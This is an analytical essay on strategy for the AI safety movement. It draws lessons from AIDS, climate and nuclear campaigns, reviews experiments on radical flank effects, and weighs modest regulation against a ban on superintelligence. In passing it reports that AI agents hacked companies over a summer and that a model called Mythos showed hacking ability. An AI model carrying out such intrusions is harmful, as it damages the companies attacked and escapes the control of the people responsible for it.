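In the AIDS movement, the same people often worked as both outsiders and insiders. Activists in New York founded ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, in March 1987, almost six years after doctors reported the first American cases. In October 1988, more than a thousand demonstrators surrounded the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Days later, the agency announced faster procedures for drugs against life-threatening diseases. A deregulation task force under Vice President Bush had also asked for quicker approvals, so the protests were not the only cause.

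Meanwhile, an ACT UP committee taught itself immunology and clinical trial design with help from a retired chemist, Iris Long. Its members wrote their own research agenda and debated it with government scientists, including Anthony Fauci, who ran the main federal AIDS research programme. Fauci came to support their proposal to give experimental drugs to patients who could not join a trial. In May 1990 ACT UP demonstrated at the National Institutes of Health, the federal medical research agency, demanding a say in its trials. That year patients' representatives joined the committees that planned the trials.

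The sociologist Steven Epstein explained in *Impure Science* (1996) that activists earned credibility by learning the scientists' language and speaking for the patients. A trial fails if patients refuse to enrol or secretly take other drugs, so the activists could help researchers as well as make trouble for them.

Access also divided the movement. In 1992 many of the treatment specialists left ACT UP to form the Treatment Action Group. Two years later the new group asked regulators not to rush the approval of a drug called saquinavir before a larger trial had shown whether it helped, which infuriated other activists. Critics could say the scientists had captured the group, but the specialists could equally have learned from earlier quick approvals, which had left patients with drugs that nobody understood well. Effective combination treatment arrived around 1996, and it is hard to say how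 much sooner it came because of the activists.

### The climate movement

Of these movements, the climate movement has used the widest range of tactics, and its work is the least complete. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that this variety works because the groups share the goal of slowing and reversing warming, even when they disagree about everything else.

Britain's net-zero law followed both public campaigning and official expert advice. Friends of the Earth campaigned for the climate bill that became the Climate Change Act of 2008, which set up an official committee of experts to advise on targets. In October 2018 ministers asked this committee whether Britain should aim for net-zero emissions, removing as much greenhouse gas as it emitted. The following April the protest group Extinction Rebellion blocked roads and bridges in London for more than a week. The Commons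 declared a climate emergency on 1 May, the committee recommended net zero by 2050 the next day, and Parliament made the target law in June.

*Where is the AI safety movement?*, a Social Change Lab article in Waging Nonviolence, credits Extinction Rebellion's "Summer of Uprising" for the emergency declaration, but the vote came before the summer. The April blockades are a more plausible cause. The blockades can't explain why ministers asked for the advice, but they may have made the advice easier to accept. An earlier campaign had helped create the institution that gave the later protesters something specific to win.

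Worldwide, the results are much poorer. Governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record in 2024, more than 50% above their 1990 level.

### Why these cases are weak evidence

Finding both insiders and outsiders in four famous campaigns shows little, because people remember the movements that won, and many failed campaigns had both too. A better test would also include times when nobody protested or protest failed. Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, tried something closer to this for the Cold War and found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms control. That is more persuasive than a single success story, but it concerns one country and one kind of decision.

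The timescales are discouraging for anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years. AIDS activists won committee seats in about three years, but they were asking for a place in research that the government already wanted to do. The campaigns that asked powerful people to give something up took twelve to forty-six years, and the climate campaign is still going.

The harms were also easier to see than AI's. Abolitionists printed a diagram of people packed into a slave ship, and AIDS activists were watching their friends die. Waging Nonviolence notes that AI's risks often seem abstract and that many people enjoy using the products. The freeze is a partial exception, because it mobilised millions against a war that had not happened. But people knew about Hiroshima, and in 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Reagan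 wrote in his diary that the film left him "greatly depressed".

### What carries over to AI

Nuclear weapons and frontier AI both depend on a few organisations and on expensive hardware. A campaign can therefore focus on a handful of companies and governments, and inspectors could visit large data centres. Climate campaigners lack this advantage because almost everyone burns fossil fuels. But the harms of AI, like those of climate change, are spread across everyone and lie mostly in the future, so few people have a strong personal reason to organise.

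Checking an AI agreement would probably be harder than monitoring nuclear tests was for Velikhov and Cochran. A seismometer thousands of kilometres away can detect a fairly small underground explosion, but nobody can tell from that distance which model a data centre is training. Developers can also copy a finished model, unlike a warhead.

Economically, AI is more like slavery than nuclear testing, because AI companies have customers and investors who would lose from a halt, while nuclear tests were not sold to the public. Parliament compensated slave owners for their losses, which few AI campaigners would want to repeat. AI campaigners also have less bargaining power than AIDS activists had, because companies can train models without their cooperation.

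Freeman argued that the activists had influence in the 1980s because both leaders already shared their ultimate goal. Something similar may now be true of AI. Irreplaceable quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing in September 2026 that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. Campaigners can use such a statement, as activists used Reagan's remarks about nuclear war. But although Reagan sincerely wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, he spent his first term building more of them because he believed that strength would bring the Soviet Union to negotiate.

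## The radical flank effect and what experiments found

Historians can't observe how the 1980s would have gone without the protesters, so past movements leave it unclear whether radicals help or hurt the moderates on their own side. Researchers call the resulting gain or loss in support for the moderates a radical flank effect. In *Radical Flank Effects*, the sociologist Herbert Haines treats "radical" as a relative term that depends on how legitimate a group's aims, language and tactics seem to the people outside the movement who matter, such as voters or officials.

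Radicals might help their cause by making moderates look reasonable in comparison, as a lobbyist asking for a new regulator does next to someone who has glued himself to a motorway. They might also draw attention to the issue. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab gave Transformer the example of Insulate Britain, whose roadblocks were unpopular but made home insulation a much more prominent issue. Moderate groups working on insulation then won policy changes. The negative effect is guilt by association, in which people who dislike what the radicals do think worse of everyone who shares their cause.

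### Civil-rights donations and votes

Haines first tested the idea with funding data. His 1988 book *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream* traces the outside income of seven American civil-rights organisations from 1952 to 1970, including gifts from churches, unions, foundations and companies. He ranked the organisations from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee. If radicals were discrediting the whole movement, donors should have given less to the moderates as protest grew more militant.

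*An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) reports that the moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, and that the civil rights movement's total grew dramatically in the 1960s. After 1965, the two most radical of the seven organizations lost income. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped to increase the moderates' funding. He also argued that Congress passed the major civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965, which met demands moderates had long made, because the alternative had become more frightening.

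The figures are uncertain because Haines had to estimate or leave out 46% of the outside income. Morgan also objects that Haines credits the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims with making moderates more acceptable, yet includes neither in the income data. Donors may simply have given more because the movement was winning. Causation could also run the other way, since a group losing money and attention to moderates may turn to radical tactics as a last resort.

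Voters reacted differently from donors. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 and found that counties near nonviolent protests shifted towards the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5%. To estimate the effect of violent protests, he compared places where it rained in April 1968, after the murder of Martin Luther King, with places that stayed dry. Rain keeps rioters at home whatever the local politics, so this comparison is closer to an experiment. Wasow estimated that violent protests moved white voters 1.5 to 7.9% towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election.

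Haines and Wasow could both be right. A foundation that followed the movement closely could tell the Urban League apart from the rioters and choose to give the League more money. A voter who saw the riots on television had less reason to distinguish moderate groups from rioters.

### Testing tactics and aims separately

Radical groups usually have both radical aims and radical tactics, so historical cases cannot easily show which of the two affects moderates. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) separated aims from tactics in two online experiments.

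In the first experiment, 1,116 Americans read about an animal-rights group. The researchers randomly varied whether the group wanted better conditions on factory farms or an end to all human use of animals. They also varied its tactics. Some participants read about peaceful marches, while others read about activists who blocked traffic, poured blood over meat trucks and in some cases advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

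Support for the moderate group averaged 5.25 out of 7 when the first group used radical tactics and 5.01 when it used peaceful ones. The second experiment, with 1,656 people, used climate groups, and the radicals damaged property and threw stones at fossil fuel employees' cars. Support for the moderates rose from 69 to 73 on a 100-point scale, and stated willingness to help them, such as by signing a petition, rose from 49 to 53. These effects are small. In both experiments, the typical spread in people's support for the moderates was about seven times as large as the difference the radicals made. The effect did not depend on political party.

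The radical groups themselves lost support. In the animal-rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group using them from 3.94 to 2.99, and radical aims cut it even more, from 4.46 to 2.53. But radical aims hardly helped the moderates. In the climate experiment, support for the moderate group did not differ significantly whether the other group wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or ban all fossil fuels within one year. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public focuses more on what activists do than on their mission statements.

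This is awkward for the AI safety movement, because most of its radicals are radical only in their aims. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. Holly Elmore hoped in 2023 that such a group would make moderates more welcome, as radical vegans had. If the American results carry over, a lawful march for a pause will do little to improve the public's view of people who ask for incident reporting. However, campaigners who talk about moving the Overton window mostly mean politicians' views of policies, while in these experiments members of the public judged groups.

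The design also favoured a positive result. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast easy to see. Simpson and colleagues say that with more time in between, people's dislike of the radicals might have made them view the moderates less favourably. There was a hint of this in the climate experiment. Part of the moderates' gain came from participants thinking that other people supported the moderates, and once the researchers allowed for that, the remaining effect of radical tactics was negative.

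### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

A more realistic test came in November 2022, when the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week climbing onto gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, to stop traffic. Social Change Lab, which had learned the dates beforehand, surveyed 1,741 people through the polling company YouGov three days before the blockade started and reached 1,415 of them again after it ended. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024), published in Nature Sustainability, reported a benefit to moderates.

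The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth, the moderate group in the survey, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. But the UN climate conference COP27 had opened the day before the blockade, and news about it could have raised support for any climate group. The researchers therefore compared individuals and found that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown more also tended to increase their support for Friends of the Earth more, by 0.09 points for each extra point of awareness.

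That link is statistically reliable but explains only part of the change. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, and each point was associated with a 0.09-point rise in support, so awareness explains about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in average support. Something else, perhaps COP27, must explain the other two-thirds.

Even the remaining third may not all be due to the blockade. Anyone who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and the conference. Social Change Lab replies that if coverage of the conference explained the link, people more aware of Just Stop Oil would also have been more supportive of climate policies, and they were not. This is a reasonable reply, but it also means that the blockade did not measurably increase support for those policies. There were also weak signs of polarisation, with people who already disliked climate groups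 becoming slightly less supportive of climate policy.

### Does disruption cost the cause support?

Disruptive groups usually make themselves less popular, whatever they do for moderates. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff named this the "activist's dilemma" in 2020, because the tactics that attract attention also put people off. Their six experiments covered movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Extreme protests made people identify less with the cause, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. PsyPost (2020) quotes the researchers' warning that a few dissidents can draw others into extreme actions even when the movement planned none.

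It is less clear whether disruptive protest also reduces support for the policies that activists want. For *Worth the Risk?*, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) gave 1,698 people in Germany a news report about climate activists protesting outside the transport ministry. Readers rated the protest 8.0 out of 11 when the activists stood in a park and 5.9 when they blocked the street, but they supported the demands equally in both cases. The sample was two-thirds male and leaned left. In further German experiments, reported in *How Confrontational Protest Shapes Public Opinion*, Schürmann also found that confrontation reduced sympathy for the activists but not support for their demands. The loss of sympathy was concentrated among left-leaning people, who would otherwise be the activists' natural allies.

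A much larger French experiment, reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, had worse results for the activists. Researchers showed each of 8,001 people in a representative sample one of several actions, from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. The extreme actions reduced support for the group, willingness to join the movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the reductions were larger for more extreme actions.

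Experiments like these rely on stories that researchers have written or chosen, which may be unusually harsh or mild. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* used real news articles. The team collected every mainstream British news article about disruptive environmental protest over two years and drew 100 at random, favouring widely read ones. They compared 2,573 people who had each read one article with 649 who had read none. Readers were more likely to name the environment as one of the country's top problems. Support for three environmental policies rose by 3%, from 47%, while the share who called themselves environmentalists fell by 5%, from 54%. These results are preliminary, and nobody knows whether the effect of a single article adds up over months of coverage or fades by the next day.

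The studies found fairly consistently that disruptive activists lose sympathy, but their results conflict on whether the cause loses support too. An AI safety group that blocks a road should therefore expect to become less popular, but it cannot be confident whether support for regulating AI will rise or fall.

### When moderates gain

Several of the same researchers also asked about moderate groups. The French team found no benefit for a more moderate climate group, which contradicts the American result with a far larger sample. Joly and colleagues found that the street blockade neither helped nor hurt Fridays for Future, the school strike movement.

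An Austrian experiment may explain some of the disagreement. *They're going too far* tested 1,407 adults and varied how a moderate climate group responded to radicals. The moderates gained support from the radicals' presence only when they actively distanced themselves from the radicals' actions, and not when they endorsed them. Distancing may not always be necessary, since the moderates in the American experiments gained support without mentioning the radicals. But participants in those experiments had just read separate descriptions of two groups with different names, so they were unlikely to confuse them.

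The radical flank effect depends mainly on the audience being able to tell radicals and moderates apart. Different tactics seem to help more than different aims. The audience also has to know that the moderates exist. Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026) point out in *Do Words Matter?* that people often read a single report about one protest, with no moderate group for comparison. A contrast effect is very unlikely in that case.

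Simpson and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink, and possibly turn into harm, if opponents persuade the public that the radicals and the moderates are really one group, whether or not that is true.

### Can anyone tell AI safety groups apart?

No published experiment appears to have tested the radical flank effect with AI protest groups, so this section relies on evidence from other movements. AI safety seems poorly placed to meet the main condition for the effect, because few people could name an AI safety organisation of any kind, whereas almost everyone in Britain has heard of Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab cautions that the positive effect may work best in large movements, where the difference between factions is clearer.

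The AI groups also have a lot in common. PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names, and Stop AI's two founders came from PauseAI (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). PauseAI's largest funder is the Future of Life Institute. Many insiders share the protesters' view of the danger but disagree with them about what to do next, and that disagreement is hard to convey in a headline.

Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, concludes that moderates are very unlikely to get the distance they need. He expects opponents to link the groups through their funding. He says senior officials in the Trump administration already watch where AI safety funding comes from and readily dismiss advice they can trace to the main funders. As a precedent, he points out that many people have judged AI safety by one of its former donors, Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive convicted of fraud.

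Critics have since made the kind of attack he predicted. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the student paper The Stanford Review, Wang (2026) presents political funds, charities, research groups and campaigners as one network behind a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown. Wang claims the network centres on effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, whose donors have paid for much AI safety work.

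Leicht's argument is persuasive for officials, who can look up a grant and have a reason to, but weaker for the general public, since most voters will never learn who funds PauseAI. The argument also matters less where groups have visibly separated. Stop AI's founders wanted to break the law, and Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out." This kind of distancing worked in the Austrian experiment, but every participant there read the statement, and most people don't read such statements in real life.

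### Would radicals appear anyway?

Moderates who avoid protest entirely may still end up with a radical flank. Transformer notes that successful movements, from women's suffrage to climate, have always included people willing to be more confrontational than the rest. If radicals will appear whatever moderates do, staying quiet won't protect anyone's reputation, and the public will see only the radicals' version of AI safety.

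Protest groups go further and argue that they make violence less likely. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) warns that without organised, peaceful movements there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". Valerie Sizemore, a leader of Stop AI, told Goldman that nonviolent organising gives people something else to do. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, made a related point about the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints.

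Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI doom, told Goldman the opposite. She thinks constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young and anxious followers even if no one calls for violence. According to The AI Daily Brief, the safety researcher Andrew Critch also expressed doubts after the April 2026 attack. He argued that activism by non-experts now adds little, because experts are already discussing the risks, while the danger of violent outbreaks is high.

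The claim that radicals are inevitable is a good reply to the idea that moderates could prevent them by keeping quiet, but public campaigning may still affect how many there are. A bigger movement reaches more unstable people, but it also has more moderators and friends who might calm them down. Nobody has worked out which effect is larger.

### The lockdown and the firebomb

News coverage of two incidents has linked AI safety with a violent fringe. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place, after callers told police that a co-founder of Stop AI had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. He had recently ended his involvement with the group after allegedly assaulting one of its leaders in a dispute and, reportedly, suggesting that it abandon nonviolence.

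On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The accused is a 20-year-old from Texas. In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Authorities found a manifesto warning that AI would wipe out humanity, Fortune (2026) reported.

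Both protest groups condemned the attack and denied that the suspect had ever been a member. PauseAI said he had posted 34 messages on its public chat server in about two years and had held no role. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told it would. If that account is right, the threat of a ban kept him from discussing violence on the forum but did not change his mind.

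Nobody has measured whether either incident caused moderate groups to lose support or access. No one seems to have published a survey that asked the same questions about AI safety organisations before and after either one.

The closest evidence is a poll from June 2026, two months after the firebomb. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), American voters preferred required safeguards to both a ban and no regulation, with negligible differences between the parties. Support for regulation had evidently not collapsed. But the poll measured opinions of policies, so people could have thought worse of the campaigners and still answered the same way.

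The evidence on access is anecdotal. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened, and had to answer questions about the suspect on landing. Elmore told Goldman of feeling "really smeared", but the article mentions no cancelled meetings. British MPs and peers still signed the September letter asking for a ban on superintelligence.

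That month Altman himself joined Dario Amodei in calling for AI development to slow down, as reported in NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). It would be wrong to credit or blame the attack for this, because AI agents had been hacking companies over the summer and the heads of AI companies had many other reasons to worry.

Researchers could still look for an effect on access in Britain, where departments publish lists of ministers' meetings. But they would learn little about ControlAI from these lists, because it had hardly any documented ministerial meetings to lose.

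## Modest demands versus a pause or ban

Demands for safer AI range from publishing a safety document to permanently giving up superintelligence. By December 2026, lawmakers or campaigners had made a serious proposal at every level in between.

### The range of demands

A transparency law is the most modest demand. It requires developers to publish how they test for catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but they can still build and sell what they like. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that Anthropic helped pass such laws in California, New York and Illinois.

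Outside testing goes further because someone other than the developer checks the model. In July 2026 a bipartisan group in the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which combined incident reporting with independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of the original sponsors, has since revised the bill, which is now one of three main proposals before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards, as *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains.

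Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A government that can only block releases has to notice the danger in time, whereas a licensing law keeps a model off the market until somebody approves it.

Rules about release don't stop a company from using an unreleased model to help build the next one. Proposals for a slower pace try to close this gap. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would let the government's AI testing centre set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the centre to ban fully automated AI research. But most of the draft's measures would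 take 18 months to start, a long time in this industry.

At the end of November, Dario Amodei followed up a September call for slower progress by outlining legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

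A freeze stops companies from training more capable models, either for a fixed time or until they meet some condition. The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter would have covered any model more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. "Freeze AI Now" was the slogan of the October 2026 walkout.

The strongest demand is a ban on superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. They would lift the prohibition if scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supported building it. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) later quoted the statement.

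The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules, and then require approval for each advanced system. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, uses a surprisingly broad definition of superintelligence, which includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. An AI no better than a person would therefore count, and some existing models arguably come close. This matters because the agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

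### What modest demands can achieve

People who make modest demands usually argue that these can pass. That is true in American states but much less so in Congress. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of them would have required transparency, incident reporting and outside audits. The Sanders–Casar bill, which would ban artificial superintelligence, also faces long odds (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

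A modest law can also produce evidence needed for a stronger one later. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious dangers but could not tell what form they would take. A detailed law written then might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real risks. Transparency would give lawmakers evidence they could use to write better rules. Amodei also concedes that such transparency measures "felt like all that was possible".

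By June 2026 Amodei wanted mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. So Anthropic moved from smaller to larger requests, as the theory of gradual progress predicts. But Amodei attributes the change mainly to Mythos, whose hacking ability made the danger obvious. The transparency laws may have helped, but there is little sign that the evidence they produced changed many minds.

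### Whether moderates are more accurate

Buck Shlegeris, in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, gives a different reason for making modest demands. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies safeguards AI companies could use. He looks for measures that a company with a small safety budget could afford, and for ways to get the company to enlarge that budget. Most of his audience works in AI, so they notice when he makes a weak argument and think less of him. They also teach him things, and he can see whether they do what he asked.

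Campaigners for radical change mostly address politicians and the public, who know less and need something to catch their attention. Shlegeris thinks many of these campaigners have become sloppy and repeat their own side's slogans, but he does not see this as a strong reason to think moderates have the right strategy. He is enthusiastic about many radical projects, and he believes that working inside AI companies poses substantial risks to people's judgement.

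Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, replied that moderates had made terrible forecasts. He cited work associated with the funder Open Philanthropy, including a median forecast of human-level AI around 2050 and a report estimating a 5% risk of catastrophe. In his view, people become moderates by believing things that sound reasonable to their friends. Another reader answered that Yudkowsky was attacking moderate beliefs, while Shlegeris had defended a moderate way of working.

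Yudkowsky had also misdescribed the risk report as giving only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build AI agents, when the figure referred to strong incentives to build a much more specific kind of system. He accepted a reader's correction. This is a small example of the scrutiny Shlegeris values, since a crowd at a rally would probably have missed the mistake. But the same reader agreed that the report was wrong in important ways, so a knowledgeable audience can catch small errors and still share a large one.

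Shlegeris's argument depends more on an advocate's audience than on the size of the demand. He admits to treating "being a moderate" and "working with people at AI companies" as much the same thing. But someone who tried to persuade Anthropic's leaders to stop training models would face equally expert criticism despite making a maximal demand, while a campaigner who promoted a modest demand such as incident reporting only at rallies would face hardly any. Company staff are also unusual experts, since their jobs depend on the work continuing.

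### The case for asking for more

Advocates of a ban often appeal to honesty. They argue that if they believe superintelligence will probably kill everyone, asking only for incident reports misleads lawmakers about the danger. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who has to stop because slowing down won't help.

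Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, also calculates how much time Anthropic's 14-day wait would add. If the company built six more generations of models before losing control, six waits would add 84 days. Amodei's recommended 60 to 90 days would add roughly 12 to 18 months, which safety researchers could do much more with. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei defends the six-week training delay as "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both are right by their own measure, because six weeks is a long delay for a company in a race but very little time to solve alignment.

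Honesty isn't a reason for everyone to campaign for a ban, though. Amodei calls stopping AI "both infeasible and undesirable", fears that authoritarian states would build it first, and believes that careful developers can make it safe. Someone with those beliefs would be dishonest to campaign for a ban. Advocates who think a ban is necessary can also honestly ask for less, if they say that it isn't enough. For example, ControlAI's statement for lawmakers mentions extinction but asks only for binding regulation.

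Maximal demands might also move the Overton window. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Three months later, Congress had three serious bills that would let the government block models, none of which would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what’s politically acceptable".

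A call for a ban may have made licensing look moderate, and the timing fits, but nobody can separate its effect from everything else that happened that year. The shift had begun earlier. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a remarkable change in the debate from April, when Anthropic announced Mythos. The summer's hacking incidents would also have made lawmakers more receptive, whatever Sanders did.

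The ban's sponsors also made good use of promises that insiders had won from AI companies. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quoted promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous. The promises were voluntary and the companies could drop them, as Anthropic did, but the sponsors could still cite them to present a pause as something the industry had already accepted in principle.

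### When a small win does harm

A government that has passed a weak law can tell worried voters that it has acted. Leicht points out that many policies would satisfy people who want AI regulated but would not make AI much safer. He makes this point against organisers who would settle for vague support for "safety policy", but it applies equally to insiders who celebrate any clause they can get.

A modest law can reduce protection. In the United States, supporters of a federal AI law usually have to accept preemption, which stops the states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. Bullock judged the Great American AI Act, a House bill, to be the best federal safety framework proposed by July 2026, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws.

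Anthropic has become less willing to accept federal preemption of state AI laws. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, said that preemption should be "surgical" and leave states free to regulate matters outside the federal law's safety functions, such as child safety. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should in most areas be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further. Advocates who had accepted a preemption deal in the summer would have given up more than they needed to.

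There is less evidence that small wins make people stop asking for more. Anthropic backed California's transparency law in 2025 and was calling for mandatory testing nine months later. But this is only one company, and it might have asked for testing sooner without a weaker law to support.

### Demands that go out of date

Leicht also objects to campaigns with a single slogan because the right policy keeps changing. If a movement had formed around pausing at the level of GPT-4, or around regulating any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, its demand would be unworkable today. Chinese models have become more competitive, and developers now get more of their improvement from what they do after the initial training. A few experts can revise their advice in a week, but members of a large movement feel betrayed when it drops its main demand.

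Leicht compares this with road safety, where campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. No similar count can show whether the risk of extinction is falling. He also sees why organisers do not just choose modest demands, since causes like whistleblower protection do not draw people to marches.

This is a strong argument against campaigning for specific numbers. It is weaker against a ban on superintelligence, which names the outcome campaigners want to prevent and leaves the technical details to others. Modest laws also go out of date, particularly if they define dangerous models by the computing power used to train them. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by letting a regulator update the rules, as the SAFE AI Act would, but a movement then has to trust that regulator with most of what it fought for.

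### A worked example

Suppose a modest law has a 50% chance of passing and would do 2 units of good, while a ban has a 2% chance and would do 50 units. Each campaign then has an expected value of 1 unit, so people who agree about the danger and the politics can still disagree about what to ask for. The choice then depends on how each campaign affects the other's chances.

Suppose some advocates are already working on the modest law and others are considering a campaign for the ban. Through a radical flank effect, the ban campaign might raise or lower the modest law's chance of passing by 10 percentage points.

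| Effect of the ban campaign | Chance of the modest law | Value of the modest law | Value of the ban | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Helps | 60% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Hurts | 40% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The ban campaign therefore adds 1.2 units if it helps and 0.8 if it hurts. If the same people could instead join a project worth 1 unit, they should campaign for the ban only in the first case.

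The modest campaign could also change the ban's chance, and each percentage point there is worth half a unit, 25 times as much as a point on the modest law's chance. If the campaign relieved enough pressure to cut the ban's chance from 2% to 1%, it would lose half of its expected good. If it instead helped to create a regulator that could one day enforce a ban, and the chance rose to 3%, it would gain the same amount.

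Nobody can estimate small chances this precisely. The ban campaign is worth 0.25 units if its true chance of success is 0.5%, and 2.5 units if the chance is 5%. The value of the modest law is just as uncertain. Someone who expects a superintelligent system to defeat every safeguard at once would put that value near zero and choose the ban.

### California's two bills

Two California bills come close to a real test of modest demands against stronger ones, although neither asked for a pause. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the first, SB 1047, in February 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent models that cost more than $100 million to train from causing disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage.

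OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, and in August Wiener dropped a proposed state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Hollywood actors also supported the bill, and it passed both houses. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security. People who want a ban also object that small wins can give false security, but Newsom's veto left California with no such law.

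Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise on what to do instead. One of its leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener expanded a narrower bill, SB 53, along those lines. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
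|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions |
| Duty of reasonable care to prevent disasters | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audits | Yes, from 2026 | No |
| Time limit for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, more for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

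Wiener gave up most of the provisions that would have forced companies to change how they build AI, and in return the opposition softened. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. After Newsom signed it, Meta called it a positive step, and OpenAI, which had never endorsed the bill, also welcomed it.

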